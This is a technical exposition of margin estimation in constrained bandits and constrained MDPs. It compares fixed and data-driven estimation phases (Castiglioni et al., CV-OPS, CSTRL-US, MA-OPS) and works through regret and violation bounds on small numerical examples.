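Each round can reduce the reward by at most 1 and increase the violation by at most 1, so a phase of √T rounds changes each by at most √T. The main algorithm's bounds are already of order √T/ρ, and ρ is at most 1, so the phase does not change the order of their leading term.

A longer phase would give a more accurate estimate, but the extra accuracy would be of little use. The main algorithm never uses a margin below T^(−1/4), and √T rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to measure margins down to about that size. The learner needs only a rough estimate of the margin from this phase, so Castiglioni and colleagues distinguish their algorithm from explore-and-exploit methods, which use the early rounds to choose the policy itself.

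For signed violation, the proof above gives a better bound than √T, because S is the signed violation of the phase. S is at most E + 2R₁ + R₂ − T₀ρ, which is of order T^(1/4) even if ρ is zero. When Condition 8.2 holds, S is below −T₀ρ/2, so the phase ends with slack that later rounds can use.

The size of the positive violation depends on the problem. In the two-action example, each play of A adds 0.4 to the policy player's regret against always playing B. A player with regret R therefore plays A at most 2.5R times and exceeds the limit by at most 0.75R in total. If R is about √T₀, or 32 in a phase of 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 24. With several constraints, the violation can be much larger. A learner that alternates between X and Y in the earlier example plays the constraint-only game perfectly but exceeds one of the two limits by 0.1 in every round, so only the √T bound applies.

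In the two-action example, playing B for a 1,000-round phase loses about 250 of the 250,000 in reward that the best feasible policy earns in a million rounds.

### What the guarantee requires in practice

With T = 1,000,000, the phase lasts 1,000 rounds. For one constraint and δ = 0.05, the confidence term is

E = √(8 · 1,000 · ln(3.6 × 10⁸)) ≈ 397,

or about 0.40 per round. The true margin is 0.1. Even if the learner plays B in every round and its costs average exactly 0.2, the estimate is 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30. In fact no data could make it positive, because costs cannot be negative and the slack in a round is therefore at most 0.3.

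If the estimate is negative, the main algorithm falls back on the floor, with its radius of 31.6 and its guarantees of order T^(3/4). The learner still has those guarantees, but it gets no benefit from the 1,000 rounds it used for estimation.

Condition 8.2 is harder still to meet. Ignoring both players' regret, it requires ρ to be at least 4E/T₀, which is 1.59 in a run of a million rounds. No margin on this scale can exceed 1, so the condition fails for every problem, and it goes on failing for every problem until T reaches about 7.7 million. For ρ = 0.1, the requirement becomes

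T₀ ≥ 12,800 · ln(360T₀²),

which holds from about T₀ = 406,000. The run must then last T₀² rounds, or about 1.6 × 10¹¹. Since T₀ grows as 1/ρ² and T is its square, the required length grows as 1/ρ⁴. Halving the margin to 0.05 raises it nineteenfold, to about 3 × 10¹² rounds.

Condition 8.2 is sufficient but not necessary, so the estimate can become useful before it holds. The next table shows the two-action example when the phase goes as well as one could expect, with the learner playing only B and observing an average cost of exactly 0.2.

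| Rounds T | Phase T₀ | Confidence term per round | Estimate ρ̂ | Radius with the estimate | Radius from the floor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 0.397 | −0.297 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 10⁸ | 10,000 | 0.139 | −0.039 | 100 | 100 |
| 10¹⁰ | 100,000 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 39 | 316 |
| 10¹² | 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.084 | 24 | 1,000 |

The estimate lowers the radius only in runs longer than about 740 million rounds. In shorter runs, a learner with a margin of 0.1 does slightly better if it skips the phase and uses the floor.

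T₀ is an input, so a user could choose a longer phase. But in a run of a million rounds, the phase would have to last about 233,000 rounds for ρ̂/2 to rise above the floor. During that time a learner playing B would give up about 58,000 in reward, almost a quarter of what the best feasible policy earns in the whole run. Even knowing ρ exactly would only lower the radius from 31.6 to 20.

The confidence term is part of the problem, because it is larger than this use requires. Castiglioni and colleagues designed it for their main proof, where it has to cover several kinds of deviation over every interval of rounds. (Their appendix has T² in place of t² inside the logarithm, which would raise the 0.40 to 0.52.) Lemma 8.1 requires a bound on only one deviation per constraint over one fixed interval. For that, the standard Hoeffding bound for variables in [−1, 1] gives √(2T₀ · ln(m/δ)), which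 is 77 in a phase of 1,000 rounds, or 0.077 per round.

With this smaller term, the estimate after 1,000 rounds of B is 0.023, a positive lower bound, but half of it is still below the floor of 0.032. The estimate now starts to help in runs of about 3.9 million rounds, down from 740 million. The substitution is worth making in any implementation of Algorithm 3, and the proof of Lemma 8.1 still holds with it.

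The fixed length is wasteful in another way, because the phase is equally long whether the margin is 0.9 or 0.01. Other procedures stop as soon as they have enough data.

### Why no first phase works under adversarial constraints

The constraint-only game does not use the reward, so Algorithm 3 works even if an adversary chooses the rewards. But no procedure that measures the margin in an initial phase, including Algorithm 3, works if an adversary chooses the costs.

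The earlier example, in which B's cost rises late in the run, can be extended to prove that no nontrivial lower bound on ρ estimated from the first phase is always valid. Suppose that B costs 0.2 during the first phase and 0.3 − ε afterwards, so ρ = ε. The learner's data from the first phase do not depend on ε, so neither does the distribution of its estimate ρ̂. To be a valid lower bound, ρ̂ must be at most ε with high probability. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, ρ̂ must be zero or less with high probability, and the trivial lower bound of zero requires no data. A longer phase does not help as long as any rounds remain after it.

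*No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) makes the same point, that the learner would have to know future costs to know the adversarial margin. Its method leaves the multiplier uncapped and does not estimate the margin, so it also does not need the √T estimation rounds when the costs are stochastic.

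An estimate that is too high can invalidate the main algorithm's violation guarantee. Suppose the learner measures ρ̂ = 0.1 and so uses a working margin of 0.05, and B's cost then rises to 0.29. If the main algorithm enters its recovery phase halfway through a run of a million rounds, the violation may have reached 0.05 for each remaining round, or 25,000, plus an allowance of order √T. But B now leaves slack of only 0.01, so the remaining 500,000 rounds can cancel at most 5,000. That leaves a violation of 20,000, which grows in proportion to T.

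The same failure can occur without an opponent, because prices or traffic can drift during a run and shrink the margin after the learner has measured it. Algorithm 3 would not detect the change. A user therefore needs some reason to think the costs in the first √T rounds are typical of the rest before relying on ρ̂.

### The precedent in bandits with knapsacks

The idea of estimating a problem constant in the first rounds comes from earlier research on bandits with knapsacks, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action, earns a reward and consumes limited resources. Consumption is never negative, and the learner can always choose an action with zero reward and zero consumption.

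In these problems the Slater margin is known. If the budget allows consumption of b per round, doing nothing leaves slack of b, and no policy can leave more. The unknown quantity is the value of the best policy. Applied to the do-nothing policy, the bound derived earlier, λ* ≤ (OPT − r(π̄))/δ, becomes

λ* ≤ OPT/b.

The knapsack learner knows the denominator and estimates the numerator. Algorithm 3 does the opposite, replacing the numerator with 1 and estimating the denominator.

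*Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks* (Agrawal and Devanur, 2015) studies a version in which the learner sees a list of features for each action before choosing, and expected reward and consumption are linear in those features. The algorithm weights consumption by a parameter Z times a vector whose entries sum to at most 1, so Z serves as the projection radius. Z must be at least OPT/b, and the regret bound requires it to be at most a constant multiple of (OPT/b + 1). The learner computes Z as follows.

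1. For T₀ rounds, it plays the action whose features point in the direction where its estimates are most uncertain.
2. It fits linear estimates of reward and consumption to the results.
3. It computes the reward of the best policy on the contexts seen so far, using the estimates and a slightly enlarged budget.
4. It adds an allowance for error, divides by the budget, and adds 1 to get Z.
5. It subtracts T₀ from the total budget, since each exploration round may have consumed up to one unit, and runs the main algorithm with twice the computed Z.

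With T₀ = √T, the regret is of order (OPT/b + 1) · h√T for h features, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires b to exceed h · T^(−1/4), which is h times the threshold of Algorithm 3. Both thresholds arise because √T observations measure an average to within about T^(−1/4). In a run of a million rounds with ten features, b must be at least 0.32. With 32 features, b must exceed 1, but a budget that large never binds. Agrawal and Devanur describe this requirement as the only downside of their result and leave open whether much smaller budgets would be enough.

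They attribute combining reward and consumption through such a parameter to their own earlier work on online packing problems, where estimating the optimum from the first few rounds was already standard. But not every knapsack method needs the parameter. A year earlier, *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks* (Agrawal and Devanur, 2014) had the learner solve a linear program in every round, with optimistic estimates of reward and consumption. The program handles the budget directly but requires more computation. *Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks for a Conversion Model* (2022) returns to this kind of strategy, partly to avoid learning Z in √T initial rounds, and uses multipliers only in its proof.

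The length of the phase need not be √T. Agrawal, Devanur and Li (2015), in *An efficient algorithm for contextual bandits with knapsacks*, consider a learner that competes with the best mixture of N given policies. With K actions and m resources, it plays actions uniformly at random for

T₀ = (12K/b) · ln(mN/δ)

rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting Z is at least 4 · OPT/b and at most 24 · OPT/b + 8. If b stays fixed as T grows, the length of the phase does not depend on T. *High-dimensional Linear Bandits with Knapsacks* (2023), which adapts the procedure of Agrawal and Devanur to problems with very many features, also finds that a phase of constant length is enough when the budget grows in proportion to T.

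Suppose the learner in the two-action example can also do nothing. The known margin is then 0.3, the best policy plays A half the time, and λ* = OPT/b = 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. With three actions, three policies and δ = 0.05, the phase lasts 491 rounds and gives a Z between 6.7 and 48. The known margin gives a radius of 2/0.3 = 6.7 without any data, so the phase does not help here. It helps when the limit is small. If the limit falls to 0.01, OPT/b is still 1.67 and Z still lies between 6.7 and 48, but 2/ρ rises to 200. The phase then takes about 14,700 rounds.

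Tightening the budget by a factor of 30 thus lengthens this phase by a factor of 30. For Algorithm 3, shrinking the margin by the same factor would lengthen the phase by a factor of at least 900, because T₀ grows as 1/ρ². Knapsack problems are easier because consumption lies between 0 and 1. A policy with a small average consumption therefore also has a small variance, and a few observations are enough to estimate the average within a constant factor. This does not hold for general constraints, where a policy can have an average slack of 0.01 while its costs vary widely from round to round.

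## Letting the data decide when estimation ends

Stradi and colleagues let the data determine the length of the estimation phase. Their learner plays the constraint-only game until it has accumulated enough slack to establish a positive margin. It then has an estimate ρ̂ and a policy whose margin is at least ρ̂. In the two-action example with δ = 0.05, the phase can end after about 38,000 episodes, though the published bound on its length exceeds nine billion.

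### The stopping rule

The setting is an episodic CMDP with L steps per episode, unknown transition probabilities and stochastic costs. The learner sees costs only for the state-action pairs it visits. Each episode t of the estimation phase goes as follows:

1. The policy player chooses a policy πₜ, and the multiplier player chooses weights on the constraints that sum to 1.
2. The learner plays πₜ for one episode and observes the costs.
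3. The policy player receives the weighted cost of each step minus the weighted limit, spread evenly over the L steps. The multiplier player receives each constraint's total excess.
4. The learner adds up the observed slack on each constraint since the start. Let Mₜ be the smallest of these totals.
5. The phase ends if Mₜ ≥ 2R₁(t) + 2R₂(t) + 8Eₜ.

R₁(t) and R₂(t) are the proven regret bounds of the policy player and the multiplier player over the first t episodes. R₁ grows as √(t ln t) and R₂ as √t. Eₜ is the concentration term,

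Eₜ = L · √(2t · ln(1/δ)).

Since nobody knows in advance when the phase will end, both regret bounds must hold after every episode. Online gradient descent has this property. For the policy player, Stradi and colleagues suggest an existing algorithm for adversarial MDPs, restarted each time the number of episodes doubles.

When the phase ends, the learner computes

ρ̂ = (Mₜ − 2Eₜ)/t.

It also keeps a policy π̂, which picks one of the t played policies at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end.

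Slack accumulates at about ρ per episode, while the threshold grows only slightly faster than √t, so the phase eventually ends if ρ is positive. If ρ is zero, the learner will probably spend the whole run trying to reduce costs.

### Why the estimate is valid

The observed slack can differ from its expected value in two ways. The costs at the visited states and actions may be unusually low, and the learner may happen to visit cheap states. Each effect contributes at most Eₜ with high probability. So the expected total slack of the played policies is at least Mₜ − 2Eₜ on every constraint. Dividing by t gives the average slack of those policies, which is exactly the slack of π̂. Since no policy has a margin above ρ,

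ρ̂ ≤ margin of π̂ ≤ ρ.

The players' regret bounds show that ρ̂ is not much too low. By the same argument as for a fixed phase, the learner's observed slack falls short of tρ by at most the two regrets plus 2Eₜ:

tρ ≤ Mₜ + R₁ + R₂ + 2Eₜ.

When the phase ends, the stopping rule ensures that R₁ + R₂ is at most Mₜ/2 − 4Eₜ. Substituting gives tρ ≤ 1.5Mₜ − 2Eₜ, which is less than 2tρ̂ = 2Mₜ − 4Eₜ because Mₜ is at least 8Eₜ. So ρ̂ is at least ρ/2, as Stradi and colleagues state. (The same inequalities in fact give 0.6ρ.)

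In the two-action example, suppose the learner plays only B and its costs average exactly 0.2. Ignoring both players' regret, the phase ends when

0.1t ≥ 8 · √(2t · ln 20),

which happens at t = 38,345. The estimate is then 0.075. The learner has given up about 9,600 in reward, or 4% of what the best feasible policy earns in a million episodes.

### Where the fourth power comes from

Stradi and colleagues prove that the phase lasts at most

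(3K₁ + 3K₂ + 10L · ln(1/δ) + L)⁴ / ρ⁴

episodes, where K₁ and K₂ are the constants in the two regret bounds. With both constants set to zero, the bound for the two-action example is 9.2 × 10⁹, about 240,000 times the figure just calculated.

Most of the gap comes from one step in the proof. One episode before the end, the stopping rule did not yet hold. Combining this fact with the lower bound on accumulated slack gives

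tρ ≤ 3K₁√(t ln t) + 3K₂√t + 10Eₜ + L.

The proof then replaces √(t ln t), √t and the constant 1 with t^(3/4), which is valid because ln t never exceeds √t. But this roughly squares the bound on t, since tρ ≤ K · t^(3/4) gives t ≤ (K/ρ)⁴, while tρ ≤ K√t gives t ≤ (K/ρ)².

Stradi and colleagues note that the fourth power would fall to a square if the policy player's regret bound had no logarithm. Even with the logarithm, solving tρ ≤ K√(t ln t) directly gives a t of order K²/ρ² times a logarithm of K/ρ. The algorithm needs no change, because the fourth power comes from the proof and doesn't affect when the phase ends.

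For the two-action example, the calculation breaks down as follows.

- With average luck, the phase ends after 38,345 episodes.
- With the worst luck that the concentration term allows, the 8 becomes a 10, and solving the inequality directly gives about 59,900.
- Using t^(3/4) raises this to 4.2 × 10⁹.
- The lemma has ln(1/δ) where its proof has √(2 ln(1/δ)), which raises it to 9.2 × 10⁹. (The lemma's version is the larger of the two only when δ is below about 0.135.)

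The next table gives the same quantities for other one-step problems with a single constraint, again ignoring the players' regret.

| Margin ρ | Average luck | Inequality solved directly | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38,300 | 59,900 | 9.2 × 10⁹ |
| 0.05 | 153,000 | 240,000 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.01 | 3.8 million | 6.0 million | 9.2 × 10¹³ |

The policy player's regret adds to these figures. If K₁ is 1 and the player's regret equals its upper bound, the phase in the two-action example lasts about 88,000 episodes instead of 38,000.

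### Confidence at a stopping time that depends on the data

The proof applies the concentration bound at the end of the phase as if the phase's length had been fixed in advance. But the phase ends when the observed slack is high, so it is more likely to end after a run of unusually low costs. A bound that holds with probability 95% after exactly 38,000 episodes need not hold with that probability at all episodes up to that point simultaneously.

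*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) repairs this step. It studies learners that balance several rewards, and one of its algorithms, CSTRL-US, starts with the same kind of estimation phase. Its concentration term replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(24mt²/δ), where m is the number of constraints and t is the episode number. The t² keeps the total failure probability across all episodes small, so the bound holds at whatever episode the phase ends.

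The repair takes many episodes if the rest of the rule stays the same. With this logarithm, the phase in the two-action example lasts about 410,000 episodes. The fixed phase of Castiglioni and colleagues had to be about as long, but here the run only has to be longer than the phase, not as long as the square of the phase's length.

In this example, the repair matters more for the proof than for the estimate, which was already unlikely to fail. Costs between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5 per episode, so the 2Eₜ that the learner subtracts is almost ten standard deviations of the total.

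Li and colleagues also solve the stopping inequality directly and obtain a length of order

(L⁴n²k + mL²)/ρ²

for n states and k actions, up to logarithmic factors. This supports 1/ρ² as the right dependence on the margin.

During the estimation phase, each episode can exceed a limit by at most L, so total positive violation is at most L times the phase's length. With high probability, every later policy and the policy that CSTRL-US returns are safe. The result requires the run to be longer than the phase.

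### When the safe policy is known but its costs are not

Li and colleagues consider an easier case, in which the learner has a strictly safe policy but does not know its margin. The learner plays this policy until its average slack on every constraint is at least

3L · √(ln(4mT/δ)/(2t)),

and then subtracts a third of this amount to get a margin estimate. The estimate is at least half the policy's true margin, with high probability. The learner never violates a constraint, because it plays only the safe policy.

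If the known policy is B and T = 1,000,000, this takes about 8,200 episodes and gives an estimate of 0.067. The phase is shorter than 38,000 episodes mainly because the rule uses a tighter concentration bound for costs in [0, 1], even though it allows for every possible stopping time.

The rule does not require the policy to stay the same from episode to episode, so a learner still searching for a safe policy could use it by applying the corresponding bound for dependent data to the policies it has played. The resulting ρ̂ would still be a valid lower bound on ρ and at least two thirds of the average slack observed so far. It would no longer be guaranteed to be at least ρ/2, because only the regret terms in the stopping rule provide that guarantee.

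In a large CMDP this may be a good exchange. Suppose episodes have 10 steps, with 100 states, 4 actions and ρ = 1, a per-round margin of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the policy player's part of the threshold in CSTRL-US is L²n√k · √t = 20,000√t. Slack accumulates at about 1 per episode, so the estimation phase cannot end before about 4 × 10⁸ episodes, even if the policy player finds an excellent policy at once, because the threshold uses its worst-case regret bound instead of its actual regret.

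### Using the estimate to set a radius

A primal-dual learner can take ρ̂ from any of these rules and set its radius to 2/ρ̂. In the two-action example with a million episodes, the shorter rule gives a radius of 30. The floor of T^(−1/4) gives 31.6 without any estimation, so the estimation phase isn't worth running. With 100 million episodes, the floor gives 100, while the phase still gives 30. The phase then takes about 10,300 episodes and loses about 2,600 in reward out of 25 million.

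The table shows the same rule applied to other one-step problems in a run of 100 million episodes. A fixed phase would last 10,000 episodes in each row.

| Margin ρ | Length of the phase | Estimate ρ̂ | Radius 2/ρ̂ | Radius from the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,140 | 0.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10,300 | 0.067 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 114,000 | 0.02 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 million | 0.0067 | 300 | 100 |

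Beyond about 114,000 episodes, the estimate would be too small to improve on the floor, so a learner that has not stopped by then should use the floor. For one constraint, this cutoff is √T · ln(4T/δ)/2, which is the fixed phase's √T episodes multiplied by a logarithmic factor. With the cutoff, the learner stops estimating early when the margin is large and exceeds √T episodes by at most that factor when it is small.

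### Regret and violation of the full algorithm

After the estimation phase, Stradi and colleagues' full algorithm, Constant Violation Optimistic Policy Search (CV-OPS), passes π̂ and ρ̂ to another of their algorithms, S-OPS. It treats π̂ as a safe policy known in advance and ρ̂ as the baseline margin. CV-OPS has no multiplier after the estimation phase and does not use ρ̂ to set a radius.

In each episode S-OPS chooses a promising candidate policy and computes an upper bound w on its cost. If w is within the limit α, it plays the candidate. Otherwise, it plays π̂ with probability

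(w − α)/(w − α + ρ̂)

and the candidate the rest of the time. The expected cost is then at most α, because π̂ costs at most α − ρ̂. With several constraints, S-OPS uses the largest of these probabilities.

A larger margin lets the learner explore more. At the start of the two-action example nothing is known about the candidate, so w = 1. With ρ̂ = 0.075, the learner plays the candidate with probability 9.7%. A learner that starts from a given policy with d = 0.02 can do so with probability only 2.8%. It might therefore accept some early violation to find a better baseline. (MA-OPS, the subject of the next section, finds one without any violation.)

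For CV-OPS, Stradi and colleagues prove these bounds, here without logarithms or the size of the CMDP:

- regret of order √T/min(ρ, ρ²) + 1/ρ⁴
- positive violation of order 1/ρ⁴, which does not grow with T.

The 1/ρ⁴ terms are the length of the estimation phase, so solving the stopping inequality directly reduces both to about 1/ρ². The ρ² in the first regret term comes from the analysis of S-OPS. Zuo and Stradi have since shown that the regret of S-OPS grows only as 1/d. They still list the older bound for CV-OPS, but their improvement should carry over because the second stage of CV-OPS is S-OPS with a margin of at least ρ/2. Regret would then be of order √T/ρ + 1/ρ².

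The violation bound counts the full L for every episode of the phase, which can greatly overestimate the violation. In the two-action example, if the policy player's regret is about √t, it reaches about 200 over a phase of 40,000 episodes, and the earlier limit of 0.75 times that regret is 150. The violation bound for the same phase is 40,000. The violation can be larger with several constraints. Alternating between X and Y in the earlier example gives a total violation of 4,000.

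The failure probabilities also add up, so with δ = 0.05 the regret bound holds with probability at least 0.35, even if the policy player's guarantee never fails. Raising that probability to 0.95 requires δ to be about 0.004, which lengthens the estimation phase from 38,000 episodes to about 71,000.

### Regret that remains even when the margin is known

The √T/ρ term matches the lower bound mentioned earlier for learners whose positive violation grows more slowly than √T. Stradi and colleagues prove that bound with two one-step problems that are too similar to tell apart. Both have a cost limit of 0.5 and a safe action with reward 0 and cost 0.5 − ρ. The other action has reward 0.5, and its cost is 0.5 in one problem and 0.5 + ε in the other, where ε = √(2/T)/4.

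To detect a difference of ε, the learner would need about 1/ε² = 8T observations, but it has only T. In the problem where the rewarding action slightly violates the constraint, the learner must play the safe action in about a fraction ε/(ε + ρ) of episodes to keep violation below order √T. Since it cannot tell which problem it faces, it plays the safe action just as often where the rewarding action is feasible, losing 0.5 in reward each time.

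With T = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.1, ε is 0.00035 and the learner has to play the safe action about 3,500 times, which gives a regret of about 1,760. The theorem itself guarantees a regret of at least √(2T)/(32ρ), or 442, with probability close to 3/4.

The margin is the same in both problems, so giving the learner ρ would not help it determine whether the rewarding action is just inside or just outside the limit. The √T/ρ term therefore comes from keeping violation low, and not knowing the margin adds an estimation phase of order 1/ρ².

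A learner that accepts positive violation of order √T can avoid both drawbacks. Stradi and colleagues' SV-OPS algorithm chooses only among policies that might be feasible given the data so far. Its regret is also of order √T, with no dependence on ρ, and it works even when no policy satisfies the constraints strictly. In short runs, it may violate the constraints less than CV-OPS. If every episode of a 38,000-episode phase counted as a violation of 1, √T would not exceed that total until T reached about 1.5 billion.

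## Searching for the margin without breaking the constraints

CV-OPS violates constraints while it searches for a cautious policy. In their preprint, Zuo and Stradi show how to avoid these violations when the learner starts with one policy known to be safe, even if that policy's margin d is much smaller than ρ. Their algorithm, Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search (MA-OPS), finds a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 in about 1/(dρ) episodes. With high probability, it satisfies every constraint in every episode of this search.

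MA-OPS's search ends with a certified lower bound on ρ. A primal-dual learner could use this bound to set its radius, although MA-OPS itself is not a primal-dual method and has no multiplier to cap.

### What a small starting margin costs

A learner that must be safe from the first episode can try an unfamiliar policy only as far as its safe policy's slack allows. In earlier methods, a small d therefore raises the regret for the whole run. OptPess-LP, the algorithm in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), has regret of order √T/d, plus a term of order 1/d² when d is below 1. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) improves the dependence on the number of states and the episode length, but the factor of 1/d remains. Its algorithm, DOPE+, looks for policies that stay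 within the limit even after it adds separate allowances for uncertain costs and uncertain transitions.

S-OPS instead mixes a promising candidate with the safe policy in each episode. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) applies the same idea to bandits. Stradi and colleagues proved a regret bound of order √T/d² for S-OPS when d is below 1. With d = 0.02 and a million episodes, √T/d² is 2.5 million, which exceeds the largest possible regret. The new bound of √T/d gives 50,000.

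The improvement comes from a closer look at the mixing rule. With one constraint, let e be the amount by which the candidate's estimated worst-case cost exceeds the limit, and let s be the probability of playing the safe policy. The rule sets s so that

s · d = (1 − s) · e.

In each episode, the safe policy's expected slack, s · d, exactly offsets the candidate's possible expected excess, (1 − s) · e. The expected number of safe-policy episodes is therefore the sum of (1 − s) · e over the run, divided by d. Each term weights the excess by the probability of playing the candidate, which is also the probability of collecting the data that will reduce e. Zuo and Stradi show that these weighted excesses add up to order √T, whatever d is. The older proof left out the weights and corrected for them at the end with the smallest possible value of 1 − s, which introduced a second factor of 1/d.

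Even so, the regret is five times what it would be with a safe policy of margin 0.1. MA-OPS first looks for such a policy, then runs S-OPS with it.

### The search loop

MA-OPS estimates the largest possible margin from above and the margin of one particular policy from below. It stops when the two estimates are within a factor of two of each other. From its exploratory episodes so far, the learner has an average cost and a confidence width for each state-action pair, and a set of transition probabilities consistent with the data. It then repeats these steps:

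1. Subtract the confidence widths from the average costs. Find the policy, and the plausible transition probabilities, that leave the most slack on the tightest constraint. This slack is the upper estimate of ρ, and the policy is the new candidate.
2. If 2d is at least the upper estimate, stop and keep the original safe policy.
3. Add the confidence widths to the average costs. For each constraint, compute the candidate's highest expected cost under any plausible transition probabilities. The smallest remaining slack is the lower bound on the candidate's margin.
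4. If twice the lower bound is at least the upper estimate, stop and adopt the candidate as the new safe policy.
5. Otherwise, play the safe policy with probability s and the candidate with probability 1 − s, choosing afresh each episode, until the candidate has had one episode. Add that episode to the data.

Steps 1 and 3 are linear programs, and s comes from the S-OPS rule. The mixture in step 5 satisfies the constraints even if the candidate alone does not. The learner does not use the safe-policy episodes in its estimates.

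With high probability, the true costs and transitions lie within the confidence bounds throughout, and then

lower bound ≤ candidate's margin ≤ ρ ≤ upper estimate.

Both stopping tests therefore guarantee a margin of at least ρ/2. The upper estimate has to be optimistic because a learner that underestimated ρ could stop too early, with a policy much less cautious than the best one. The learner will rely on the lower bound for safety, so that bound has to be pessimistic.

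These tests compare two numbers computed from the data and, unlike the stopping rule of CV-OPS, do not involve the worst-case regret of a learning algorithm. The search can therefore end as soon as the confidence widths are small enough.

### The search in the two-action example

Suppose the learner starts with the policy that plays A one time in five, which has a cost of 0.28, so d = 0.02. The next table shows the search with a 5% failure probability, assuming that observed average costs equal their true values. For safe-policy episodes, the table gives the expected number.

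| Exploratory episodes | Upper estimate of ρ | Lower bound for B | Safe-policy episodes per play of B | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.7 | 35 | 0 |
| 1,860 | 0.37 | −0.17 | 8 | 37,000 |
| 14,300 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 86,000 |
| 150,400 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0 | 234,000 |

At first the learner must allow for the possibility that a candidate always costs 1, which is 0.7 above the limit. Offsetting one such episode takes 35 episodes with a slack of 0.02. After about 14,300 exploratory episodes, the learner has established that B is feasible and can play it without mixing. Most of the exploratory episodes come after this point, when the learner is measuring how far B's cost is below the limit.

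The learner also plays A about 900 times, because A's constraint cost might be low. Each play requires an average of 35 safe-policy episodes, for a total of about 31,000.

The whole search takes nearly a quarter of a run of one million episodes and loses about 41,000 in reward. Much of that time and loss comes from wide confidence intervals. The Hoeffding bound in Zuo and Stradi's proof would allow intervals for the average costs that are narrower by a factor of √8, with the same guarantee. With these narrower intervals, the search in this example takes about 24,000 episodes and loses about 4,200 in reward.

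### Why 1/(dρ) episodes are enough

The proof tracks the gap between the upper estimate and the lower bound. While the search continues, the lower bound is less than half the upper estimate, so the gap is more than half the upper estimate and therefore more than ρ/2.

The gap also cannot stay large for long. It is at most a constant multiple of the confidence widths that the candidate is expected to encounter during an episode, with an extra factor of L for errors in the transitions. Each visit to a state-action pair reduces its width, roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. Lemma 5.1 adds up these widths and shows that the gaps over n exploratory episodes total at most K√n, where

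K = L|X|√|A|

up to constants and logarithms. |X| is the number of states, counting a state once for each time step, and |A| is the number of actions. Combining this with the lower limit on each gap gives

nρ/2 < K√n, so n < 4K²/ρ².

So the search needs at most about 1/ρ² exploratory episodes. Substituting this n into K√n shows that the gaps add up to at most 2K²/ρ.

Lemma 5.2 bounds the expected number of safe-policy episodes between exploratory ones. By the mixing rule, the expected number before each exploratory episode is s/(1 − s), which is at most e/d. The excess e is never larger than the gap, because the upper estimate is positive and the lower bound is −e when the candidate might violate a constraint. The expected total is therefore at most the sum of the gaps divided by d, or 2K²/(dρ).

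The number of safe-policy episodes is random, but Zuo and Stradi show that, with high probability, it is at most twice its expected value plus a term of order L/d. Since d is at most ρ, 1/(dρ) is at least 1/ρ². Theorem 3 bounds the whole search by order K²/(dρ) episodes.

The learner always plays the candidate with probability at least d/L. Simply dividing the number of exploratory episodes by this probability overcounts, because s is close to 1 only at the start, when the learner knows little about its candidates. For d = 0.02 and ρ = 0.1, the division gives 1/(dρ²) = 5,000 instead of 500.

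The search length does not depend on T, not even logarithmically. The costs must be stochastic, as they must be for any procedure that estimates the margin from early data, but an adversary may choose the rewards.

### Regret over the whole run

After the search, MA-OPS runs S-OPS from scratch with a safe policy whose certified margin is at least ρ/2. Its total regret is of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

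The table compares the bounds of methods that never violate the constraints, for d = 0.02, ρ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000. It omits constants, logarithms and the size of the CMDP.

| Method | Regret bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S-OPS, original analysis | √T/d² | 2,500,000 |
| OptPess-LP and DOPE+ | √T/d + 1/d² | 52,500 |
| S-OPS, new analysis | √T/d | 50,000 |
| MA-OPS | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 10,500 |

The search adds 500 to the regret bound and removes 40,000 from it. These figures illustrate how the bounds depend on the two margins, but they do not predict the regret in the two-action example, where the search alone adds far more than 500.

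The first term of the MA-OPS bound is larger whenever T exceeds 1/d², which is 2,500 here. In longer runs, the regret bound has the same order as it would if the learner had started with the most cautious policy.

### Why a safe learner cannot search much faster

Zuo and Stradi prove a lower bound on regret of the same order, √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), for any learner that satisfies the constraints in every episode with high probability. The proof uses two pairs of one-step problems. The problems in each pair have the same rewards, the same safe action and the same values of both margins, and differ only in the costs of the other actions.

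The first pair gives the √T/ρ term. It adds a safe action of margin d to the construction of Stradi and colleagues described earlier, where the learner cannot tell whether a rewarding action meets the limit or slightly exceeds it.

The second pair gives the 1/(dρ) term. With d = 0.02, ρ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.5, the costs are as follows.

| Action | Reward | Cost in the first problem | Cost in the second problem |
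|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe action | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| U | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| V | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

In each problem, one of U and V is both the best action and the most cautious one, and the other breaks the constraint. Until the learner knows which is which, it can play only policies that are safe in both problems. Averaged over the two problems, U and V each exceed the limit by 0.05, while the safe action leaves slack of 0.02. The learner can therefore choose U or V with a total probability of at most 0.02/0.07, or 29%. In general, this maximum is 2d/(ρ + 2d), which is of order d/ρ when d is small.

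The learner gets information only when it plays U or V. The cost of each is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 differs by 3ρ between the two problems, so telling the problems apart takes about 1/ρ² observations. If the learner gets one observation every ρ/d episodes, it needs about 1/(dρ) episodes and loses at least two thirds of a unit of reward in each episode.

A learner allowed to violate the constraints could play U until it could distinguish the two problems, which would take about 1/ρ² episodes. Satisfying the constraints throughout the search therefore multiplies the number of episodes by about ρ/d for this pair of problems.

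The theorem establishes only how regret grows, because its constants are very small. The proof guarantees that the learner stays cautious for 1/(768dρ) episodes, rounded up, which is one episode when d = 0.02 and ρ = 0.1.

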